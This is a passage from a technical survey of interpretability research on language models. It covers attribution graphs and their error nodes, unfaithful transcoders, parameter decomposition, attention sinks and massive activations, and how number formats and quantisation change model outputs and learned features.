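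$$\hat{y}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W^{(k \to l)}\, a^{(k)}$$

After the third step, the corrected model matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that the match holds only on the given input, because the error terms are specific to it. Error nodes also have no incoming connections, so the explanation stops wherever a path reaches one.

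The largest feature-based replacement for an 18-layer model, with 10 million features, had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features left a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

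Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from non-error nodes, weighted by each node's influence. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens. Suppose the output depends on a chain of three steps, and 20% of the input at each step comes from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8³, or 0.51. In one of Anthropic's example graphs, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, they were 0.78 and 0.37.

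### When the graphs give insight

In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, such as the model's two-step reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin, come from these successes, and they say that even in these cases their findings cover only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

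Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned rhyme in about half the rhyming poems they examined from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the other half, the model may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may have lacked the relevant features.

When Ameisen and colleagues used scrambled spelling to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder's training data presumably contained little text like this. This failure is especially relevant to safety because attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual, and a dictionary trained on ordinary text is likely to do worst on unusual prompts.

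Freezing attention causes a different kind of gap. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph showed that a feature on option B led the model to answer "B". It did not show how the model identified B as correct, because the model used that information to set its attention, which the graph treated as fixed.

### Improvements since 2025

A later update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread added a way to decompose attention, which in principle fills much of this gap. In ordinary models, though, dozens of heads can contribute to one connection. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, therefore continue training the model with a penalty on the number of links between tokens, while holding the loss near its original level. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% of its attention links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to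 about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. However, the resulting graphs explain the new model, which may not work the same way as the original.

Progress on the error nodes has been slower. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) lets a transcoder divide a fixed number of active features among the layers differently for each token. Compared with giving every layer the same number, this raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over 100 prompts. An older design came second on replacement score, despite the worst reconstruction of the four tested, because it used 452 active features per token instead of 360. A better score may therefore just mean that the graph has more features to read.

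Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* reports that cross-layer transcoders found interesting structure without much guidance. It also reports hints that different sparse models may break the same mechanism down differently. If so, the features may not correspond to steps the network takes, even when the error is small.

### Matching outputs by a different method

SAEs describe what an activation contains, while transcoders also replace the computation that produced it. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can go wrong. The network in his example computes the absolute value of each input separately:

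$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learns this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training data one repeated input *p*, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else. The correct solution needs three active features on *p*. The transcoder learned a sparser alternative, a single feature that recognises *p* and outputs *p*, even though the network treats *p* like any other input.

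For example, this extra feature could be ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2), added to each of the first three outputs. On *p* it equals 1, so all three outputs are correct. If *x*₁ is lowered to 0.5, the network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1. The extra feature also falls to 0.5, so if the ordinary features stay off near *p*, the transcoder outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. An intervention on *x*₁ would therefore seem to affect the second and third outputs, which don't depend on *x*₁ in the network.

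The difference is visible in the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes with each input. Near *p*, on the first three coordinates, it is:

$$J_{\text{network}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad J_{\text{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Olah added a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians during training, and the extra feature disappeared. He calls this result preliminary and doesn't recommend matching the Jacobians exactly in real models, since superposition should add small effects to the Jacobian that are not worth explaining.

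Training for sparsity can also push cross-layer transcoders to change the mechanism. Suppose a network detects A, uses it to compute B in one layer, and uses B to compute C in the next. A transcoder can mimic this with a feature for each step, but it is sparser to use one early feature that responds to A and writes the results of both steps. The graph then shows A causing C directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known circuit, where the transcoder turned a deep circuit into a sum of shallow ones and still matched the model's behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues count shorter paths as an advantage of their method because the graphs are easier to read, but they acknowledge the risk of misrepresenting the mechanism.

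Tests on real models give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues found that one feature's influence on another in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also applied the same disturbances to the original model and the corrected replacement. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse on this test despite having smaller reconstruction errors.

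In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured Jacobians in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In a late layer, the transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's, compared with 0.58 for the two matrices above. Nearly all the agreement between the transcoder and the MLP came from features that closely matched a single neuron. Without those features, the similarity was about 0.05.

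They also kept only each MLP's most active neurons and trained a linear correction for the output. This version had a much larger squared error than a transcoder but kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. So ranking two explanations by reconstruction error can put them in the wrong order. The comparison favours the neurons somewhat, because they trained the correction partly to preserve predictions, while standard transcoders learn only to reproduce activations.

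Other features may still be useful. Transcoders had a feature that fired on the right phrase for 75.6% of the two-word phrases tested, while individual neurons almost never did. But the features a transcoder learns, like those an SAE learns, can change with the random starting point. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each, only about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other.

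### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition tries to avoid substitutes altogether by dividing up the network's own weights. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices plus a leftover Δ:

$$W = \sum_{c} u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each term in the sum is a subcomponent. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that each subcomponent reads how far the input points along *v* and writes a proportional amount along *u*. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms in superposition.

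Many sets of subcomponents add up to the same matrix. To choose among them, the method trains a second network to give each subcomponent an importance *g* between 0 and 1 on every token. It then multiplies each subcomponent by a number *m* between *g* and 1 and checks whether the model's output stays the same. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 must stay intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be removed wholly or partly. The training loss has five terms:

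| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output when the values of *m* are random |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging values of *m* that a search can find |
| Importance | High importance values, so that few subcomponents count on each token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens |
| Leftover | The size of Δ |

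The output must stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents is removed. Suppose one subcomponent raises a logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removed all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would miss them. Removing just one changes the logit by 5, so both count as important.

The same requirement rules out a lookup table, in which each training example has its own component that produces the right output on that example and is marked as unimportant on all others. Leaving some of the components marked as unimportant switched on would disrupt the output, and the adversarial search should find this.

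### Results and limits of parameter decomposition

The first version of the method stored every component as a full copy of the network's parameters, which took too much memory for large models. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced these copies with the simple matrices above. Both earlier methods recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that involved superposition or spanned several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues added the adversarial and frequency terms and applied the method to a whole four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

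Bushnaq and colleagues divided a language model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 remained in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them per token. Some attention subcomponents had a clear role spread over several heads, which a head-by-head description would obscure. Editing one subcomponent changed which emoticons the model predicted.

The explanation is still far from complete, however:

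| Version of the model | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random values of *m* | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The subcomponents marked as important on each token recover about as much as the GPT-4 SAE did, though they replace all the decomposed matrices rather than just one layer's activations. The models are too different for a close comparison. Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their method with transcoders on the same small model. Their method gave a better trade-off between sparsity and loss when each method used its standard training objective, but had no clear advantage when the objectives were matched.

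The adversarial results are the most worrying for safety. The search for damaging values of *m* could alter only what the method had marked as partly or wholly unimportant, yet the KL divergence from the original output reached 0.83 after 20 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is the right goal, because a search can combine many tiny effects that would never matter together in practice. But they have no principled way to decide how much is enough.

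They also acknowledge that knowing which weights matter doesn't explain how the nonlinear parts of the network combine their results. Some subcomponents still seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the input pointed along *v* or in the opposite direction.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data. This could make the method practical for larger models, especially for studying one known behaviour. It is less suited to finding unknown dangers, because the researcher must already have examples that trigger the mechanism.

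## Attention sinks and massive activations

Attention sinks are the main example of something researchers leave out of explanations because it seems to do nothing, rather than because their methods can't capture it. In most language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever it is. Circuit diagrams usually omit this, but many heads produce little output only because the sink is there.

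### How a head does almost nothing

Because softmax weights sum to one, a head has to attend to something even when no earlier token is relevant. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, describes this constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks.

Suppose a head gives the first token a score of 8 and ten other tokens a score of 2 each. The first token's weight is then:

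$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + 10\,e^2} \approx \frac{2981}{2981 + 74} \approx 0.976$$

The other ten tokens share the remaining 2.4%. The head writes a weighted average of the tokens' value vectors, so if the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head writes only 2.4% of the unweighted average of the other ten value vectors. Without the first token, each of the ten would get 10% of the weight, and the head would write the full average, about 41 times as much, even though the ten scores hadn't changed.

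The same head can still attend strongly to a particular token. If one of the ten tokens scored 12 instead of 2, it would take 98.2% of the weight. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head like this in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the first token. In the paper's example, the first token has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest.

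### The sink circuit in GPT-2

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced how GPT-2 small produces its sink. In GPT-2, the query from position *i* and the key from position *j* are both linear functions of the residual stream *x* plus a learned constant, called a bias:

$$\text{score}(i, j) \propto (x_i W_Q + b_Q)\cdot(x_j W_K + b_K)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, *b*<sub>Q</sub> · (*x*<sub>j</sub>*W*<sub>K</sub>), depends on *j* but not on *i*. If it is large for the first position, it pushes every later position to attend there. Ran-Milo and colleagues explain its size in three steps:

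1. GPT-2 adds a learned vector to each token's embedding to mark its position, and the first position has its own vector.
2. The first layer's MLP turns this vector into a signal with extremely large values in three of the 768 coordinates.
3. In most later heads, the key weights turn this signal into a key that points in nearly the same direction as the query bias.

They tested each step on 300 extracts of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long. The table gives the average attention from tokens in the second half of an extract to the first position, in layers 4 to 11 of 12.

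| Intervention | Attention to first position | Share of normal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.3% | 100% |
| Zero the first token's embedding, but keep its position vector | 56.1% | 99.7% |
| Replace the first position's vector with the second's | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 9.9% | 17.5% |
| Swap the MLP-processed position signals of positions 1 and 2 | 3.5% | 6.2% |
| Make the same swap with the raw position vectors | 55.7% | 99.0% |
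| Skip every MLP | 28.3% | 50.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% | 44.7% |
| Zero the key weights for the three large coordinates | 36.7% | 65.2% |
| Zero the key weights for three random coordinates | 56.3% | 100% |

The experiments give very good evidence that the sink depends on the first token's position, not its identity, and that later layers use the processed signal instead of the raw one. The account of the heads is less complete, because almost half of the sink remains without the query biases, and Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other parts must contribute. Skipping every MLP also disrupts far more than the step they wanted to test.

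Other models must produce sinks differently. Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that sinks also appear in models without query biases, without MLPs, or without any position vectors. They infer that sinks serve a structural need, which models learn to meet with whatever parts they have. Their experiments show how one small model makes a sink, but don't test whether the sink is useful.

### Massive activations

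The three large coordinates in GPT-2 are examples of massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this term for an activation whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama 2 7B, the largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 activations the paper displayed at one layer were massive. These always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break.

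Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how massive activations lead to attention sinks in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so each attention block applies a fixed linear map to it. This pushes the token's vector towards a particular direction, which an early MLP amplifies into a few huge values. In the seven models they tested, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed first.

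Each later block first divides its input by a measure of the input's size. Take two tokens with the activations (1000, 2, −1, 3) and (1000, −4, 5, 1). Dividing each by its root mean square, which is about 500, gives (2, 0.004, −0.002, 0.006) and (2, −0.008, 0.010, 0.002). The results are almost the same, so the two tokens produce almost the same key. A head becomes a sink head if its queries match this nearly constant key better than they match ordinary keys.

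To find out what massive activations do, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed them at the layer where they first appear. Setting four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their average values left it at 68.94%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. Accuracy therefore depends on these values being large but hardly on their small variations between prompts, so in effect they are extra parameters stored in the activations.

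Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on more models and found that only the second result generalised well. They measured perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that guessed uniformly among *N* tokens would have a perplexity of *N*. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

| Model | Original | Set to zero | Set to average |
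|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Falcon 2 11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 | 30.42 |

Owen and colleagues found no clear way to predict which models would fail. The GPT-2 result is surprising because GPT-2's sink circuit relies on massive activations. Later layers may rebuild these activations after the intervention, or GPT-2 may not need its sinks much to predict ordinary text. Perplexity alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

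Massive activations are one way for a model to create sinks, but it can have either without much of the other. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. An extra normalisation step after each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed (46.0% to 44.7%). When they trained a model to predict only tokens beyond the first 1,024, the largest activation rose to 38,470 and the share of heads with a sink fell to 13.0%.

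### What attention maps and circuit diagrams miss

On an attention map, the first token often gets so much attention that it looks like the most important word in the prompt. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether its meaning was the reason by feeding models random tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token more than 30% of its attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens, so the meaning of the first word can't be the main cause.

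When Gu and colleagues repeated a single token throughout the input, the share of heads with attention sinks in Llama 3 8B fell to zero. Llama has no separate vector for each position, so identical tokens produce identical activations at every position. All of them then have massive activations, and the attention spreads out across them. GPT-2 XL does have position vectors, and 62% of its heads still had sinks. The two models' attention maps look alike on ordinary text, so this difference is visible only with an unusual input.

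Calling a head inactive can also be misleading. The head in the worked example writes almost nothing, so a circuit diagram would omit it. But its output stays small only while it attends to the sink. If an experiment weakens the sink, the head starts writing an average of the other tokens, and a researcher could mistake the result for an effect of whatever the experiment was meant to remove.

This could affect a large part of a model. Barbero and colleagues found strong sinks in about 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B. When they removed the special token that opens every text in Gemma 7B, attention became more spread out in the heads they show. Changing one word, such as "greatest" to "best", then altered the representations of other tokens much more than it did with the special token in place. Outliers can also depend on each other. According to *Mind the Spike* (2026), models that process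 both images and text can have one massive activation at a text token and another at an image token. Blocking the image token's attention to the text token suppressed the image outlier on 75% to 100% of images.

These experiments show that disturbing a sink has widespread effects. Such effects may have distorted published circuits, but the studies did not test this, since they measured attention, loss and internal changes rather than circuit scores. Zero ablation clearly carries this risk. Mean ablation is safer, but only if the researcher averages each position separately. If a coordinate is 2,500 at the first of 40 tokens and close to zero at the others, its average over all positions is about 62, so replacing the first token's value with that average would remove most of the massive activation. Owen and colleagues avoided this problem by computing separate averages for first tokens and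 later ones.

### What sinks are for

Gu and colleagues think the first token stores spare attention without contributing much to the output, as in the worked example. Sun, Chen and colleagues think sinks add a useful constant. In Llama 2 7B, they found that the sink tokens' contribution to a head's output was nearly identical at every position. They also gave each head in a small GPT-2 model an extra learned key and value, and massive activations disappeared. But when Owen and colleagues tried this on a Llama model with a billion parameters, the largest activation rose slightly, from 1,416 to 1,512.

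Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and too much mixing makes the tokens' representations alike. A sink slows this down by making some heads contribute little. Barbero and colleagues predict stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, and report evidence for both. But Gu and colleagues compared several model families and found a clear trend with size only in Pythia.

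The evidence on text length is also hard to interpret. If the head in the worked example had 1,000 other tokens to attend to instead of ten, the sink's weight would fall from 97.6% to 28.7%. Keeping a head quiet in a longer text therefore requires a larger gap in scores, whatever the reason for keeping it quiet. Sun, Canziani and colleagues also found that raising the maximum training length from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens barely changed the share of sink heads, while excluding short contexts nearly eliminated sinks in some runs. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby words and ignore distant ones.

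These theories are partly compatible, since a head might produce little output both to limit mixing and to ignore distant words. The main disagreement is whether a sink's value vector is negligible or adds something. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) shows that both kinds of sink exist in vision transformers. Some have very small value vectors and suppress a head's output, while others have value vectors of ordinary length and broadcast the same update to many positions.

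Fesser and colleagues also prove that a strong sink can suppress the output only if its own value vector is small. If every relevant position gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, and the head's output has length at most δ, then

$$\|v_{\text{sink}}\| \le \frac{\delta + \varepsilon V_{\max}}{1 - \varepsilon}$$

where *V*<sub>max</sub> is the length of the longest value vector. With 97.6% of the attention on the sink and an output no longer than 5% of *V*<sub>max</sub>, the sink's value vector can be at most 7.6% of *V*<sub>max</sub>.

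Their interventions confirmed the difference. Zeroing the value vectors of the first kind of sink had little effect on the model's final representations, but replacing them with ordinary value vectors was disruptive. For broadcasting sinks, zeroing the value vectors was disruptive. Researchers can't distinguish the two kinds from an attention map, so they should at least check a sink's value vector before dismissing it as inactive.

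### Giving heads an off switch

If heads use sinks to stay quiet, they should need them less when they have another way to do so. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested this by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1. In its simplest form, with *a* for the attention weights and σ for the sigmoid function, the output at position *i* becomes:

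$$o_i = \sigma(x_i \cdot w) \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

In a model with 15 billion parameters, the most effective version used a separate gate for each coordinate of a head's output. It cut average attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity improved from 6.03 to 5.76. Sinks are therefore not essential for good predictions, and a gate can serve any function they have.

Qiu and colleagues' less successful gates suggest that attention sinks form unless heads can switch themselves almost completely off at some positions and not others. When the gate couldn't go below 0.5, and so could at most halve a head's output, first-token attention stayed at 45.1%. When the gate couldn't respond to the input, first-token attention was 36.4%. A gate on the value vectors alone reduced typical massive activations from 1,053 to 125 but left first-token attention at 29.7%. Consistent with this,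 when Gu and colleagues replaced the softmax with scores that don't have to sum to one, no sinks formed in models with up to a billion parameters.

This is strong evidence that many sinks are a substitute for an off switch, but they may have other uses. In vision transformers, Fesser and colleagues found that gating removed the sinks that suppress output but increased the number that broadcast. A gated language model's attention maps should be easier to read, but anyone explaining the model would also have to look at the gates, because high attention has no effect if the gate is closed.

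### A sink with no unique location

Mamba models have no softmax attention, but they have something similar to an attention sink. They process text from left to right and keep a compressed summary of it, called the state. For each token, a gate controls how strongly the token overwrites the state. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, found that this gate responds unusually strongly to the first token of a text and to line breaks. They call this a state sink.

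In Mamba-2, groups of channels called heads share a gate. Jiang and Zhang selected two sets of 254 heads each in the 2.7-billion-parameter model. One set contained heads whose gates respond specifically to the opening token, and the other contained those with the highest activation. The sets had only 13 heads in common. Removing the first set raised the loss on the next few tokens by 1.70 more than removing random heads did, and removing the second raised it by 2.40 more. If Jiang and Zhang had tested only one set, they could have mistaken it for the only circuit.

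The 13 shared heads explain part of this. Jiang and Zhang repeated the test without them in two models, on two kinds of prediction each. At least one of the remaining sets still mattered in all four cases, but both mattered only for the larger model's predictions of line breaks. That case is good evidence for two separate sets of important heads. The other three cases mainly show that neither method reliably finds all the heads that matter.

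Jiang and Zhang also found that the heads in the first set were important, but not because of the signal used to select them. Changing the input-dependent part of these heads' gates moved the loss by at most 0.16, while suppressing the heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. The gate as a whole may matter more than this suggests, because part of its value comes from a fixed bias that the first intervention left in place. With all heads intact, the larger model found a fact hidden in a long text in all 30 trials. It failed every trial when the first set was removed, but still succeeded in all 30 when a random set of the same size was removed instead.

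The problem did not appear in the older Mamba-1, where each channel has its own gate and the selected channels did carry much of the effect. Jiang and Zhang suspect that sharing a gate spreads the effect over overlapping sets of heads, although the two models also differ in other ways. They recommend selecting heads by a second method and then ablating the heads that appear in only one of the two sets. This takes only two extra ablation runs, so it seems reasonable to require it of anyone who claims to have located a sink or any other behaviour.

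## Rounding and number formats

Explanations of networks usually treat activations as exact numbers, but a computer stores each one with a limited number of digits. Most language models run in BF16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant decimal digits. This rounding can change a model's answers and, during training, what the model learns, though ignoring it often does no harm.

### How BF16 rounds

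A floating-point format stores a number as a sign, a power of two and a fraction. BF16 has 7 bits for the fraction, so it has 128 evenly spaced values from each power of two up to the next. Between 256 and 512 these values are 2 apart, which means that BF16 can store 256 and 258 but not 257. A result exactly halfway between two neighbours goes to the one whose last bit is zero, so 257 becomes 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

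$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 256 + 1 \;\to\; 256 \qquad\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 256 + 2 \;\to\; 258$$

Other formats divide their bits differently:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Gap between neighbours from 256 to 512 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00003 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.25 | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 2 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

Rounding can erase small updates to large coordinates. The largest massive activation in Llama 2 7B was about 2,600, and BF16 values of that size are 16 apart. If the model stores its residual stream in BF16, a block that adds less than 8 to this coordinate leaves it unchanged. Near the median activation of 0.2, BF16 values are only 0.001 apart. The lost updates may not matter much in this case, since replacing the massive activations with their averages barely affected the model's accuracy.

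### The same model on different hardware

A GPU computes a long sum by splitting it into parts and adding them in parallel. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs and the batch size (how many prompts are processed together). Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by running four models on 12 combinations of these settings in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. They used greedy decoding, which always picks the token with the highest score and so should give the same output every time.

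When a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek answered a set of competition problems under 12 settings, more than 90% of its answers differed somewhere between settings in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On a harder set of only 30 problems, where each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, the standard deviation of its accuracy across settings was 9 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. On the first, larger set, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 1 point.

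Yuan and colleagues show a point where two runs produced different words. In the first run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the second, both had about 46.6%, and the model chose "have" by a very small margin. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 values from 16 to 32. Changing one logit by one rounding step would be enough to explain the different word.

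They recommend either using FP32 for a single greedy run or reporting several randomly sampled runs with error bars. FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. As an alternative that uses less memory, they store the weights in BF16 but do the arithmetic in FP32, which kept the share of diverging answers below 3.4%.

### BF16 against FP16

Changing the number format has a similar effect, even on the same hardware. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared BF16 and FP16 on models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. Repeated runs in the same format gave identical outputs, but switching formats changed the output for 49% to 100% of prompts. The 100% rates come from Qwen models that seem to produce values too extreme for FP16, which is a separate problem. For TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), outputs differed on 59% of school maths problems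 and 64% to 70% of programming tasks.

Rounding error builds up through all the layers on every prompt, but it changes a token only if it closes the gap between two candidates. Suppose token A has the highest logit, *z*<sub>A</sub>, and switching formats changes the logits by δ. Token B overtakes A when

$$\delta_B - \delta_A > z_A - z_B$$

If token A's logit leads token B's by 0.02, raising B's by 0.015 and lowering A's by 0.01 puts B ahead. In TinyLlama, switching formats typically changed a logit by about 0.026. Du and colleagues found that the top-two margin, the gap between the two highest logits, was 0.039 at the first token where outputs diverged, compared with 5.733 at similar points in outputs that stayed the same. In 30 of the 59 outputs that diverged, the top two tokens were exactly tied in BF16. The error in the last layer's activations was no larger in these cases than in the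 others.

To find where the change happens, Du and colleagues ran the model in BF16 but replaced one layer's output with its value from the FP16 run. This is activation patching with the same prompt in two formats. They used 34 prompts for which a single step was enough to reproduce the different token.

| Where they inserted the FP16 value | How often the model then chose the FP16 token |
|---|---|
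| One of the first 21 layers | about 36% |
| The last layer | 65% |
| The final normalisation, just before the logits | 71% |

They conclude that the rounding in the last few steps usually decides which token wins. This is plausible, but they did not run a control with random error of the same size. With margins this small, almost any disturbance might flip some tokens, so the 36% is hard to interpret. Earlier error also matters more than the table suggests. On 25 of the 59 diverging prompts, the two formats agreed when the researchers recomputed the step from scratch, so the difference depended on the keys and values that each run had saved from earlier tokens.

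The mechanism suggests recomputing the logits in FP32 when the margin is below 0.001, which happens on about 1% of steps. This repair raised TinyLlama's agreement on the maths problems from 41% to 63% and added less than 4% to the running time. Recomputing the logits at every step gave slightly less agreement (60%), apparently because it disturbed tokens that had been safe. Doing all the arithmetic in FP32 gave 88%. The remaining disagreement comes from the stored weights, which the two formats round differently. The repair stopped helping with eight prompts per batch, and did almost nothing when one of the two versions used 8-bit arithmetic throughout.

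Differently worded outputs often lead to the same result. On one set of programming tasks, Qwen2.5-3B wrote identical code in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but 97.6% of tasks had the same outcome when the researchers ran the code. On 100 maths problems, though, the same model got 9 right only in BF16 and 10 right only in FP16. These 19 changes barely affected its total scores, which were 27 in BF16 and 28 in FP16. Llama 3.2 3B, which performed better, had changes on only 2% of problems.

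### What quantisation does to features

Developers often save memory by rounding a trained model's weights much more coarsely, a process called quantisation. In a simple 6-bit scheme, each group of weights has a step size equal to its largest weight divided by 31. If the largest weight is 0.62, the step is 0.02, so a weight of 0.013 becomes 0.02 and a weight of 0.009 becomes 0.

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested whether features found in the original model behave the same way after quantisation. He applied existing SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to the original and quantised models on the same text, then measured how well each feature's activations correlated between the two. He classed a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was lower.

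| Bits per weight (Gemma 2 2B) | Survived | Degraded | Damaged | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% |

Perplexity improved at 7 bits, although almost a fifth of the features had degraded. At 6 bits, perplexity was only slightly worse, although nearly half of the features had degraded. In Pythia, 36.6% of features were degraded at 6 bits and 1% were damaged. Features with low peak activations were the most vulnerable. In Gemma, 5% of features in the lowest quarter by peak activation survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% in the highest quarter.

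The improvement at 7 bits may not carry over to normal use, because something about the test setup may have hurt Gemma's performance. Before quantisation, its perplexity was 459 in this test and 46 in a second test with more context. Even 46 is worse than the 30 that Owen and colleagues measured for the much older GPT-2, though the two models split text into tokens differently. The survival rates also depend on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raised Pythia's 6-bit survival rate from 62% to 80%.

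Duan simulated the rounding and did not intervene on any features, so the study doesn't show whether a degraded feature has the same effect on the output. But a developer who monitors a model by watching one feature should still check that feature again in the quantised version, even if that version has a good perplexity score.

With fewer bits, the explanation itself can stop applying. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied fact recall in Llama 3.1 8B after rounding it with a more careful method. At 4 bits, when the model made new mistakes, the right answer usually stayed among its top few candidates. At 2 bits, the right answer typically fell thousands of places, and accuracy dropped to zero.

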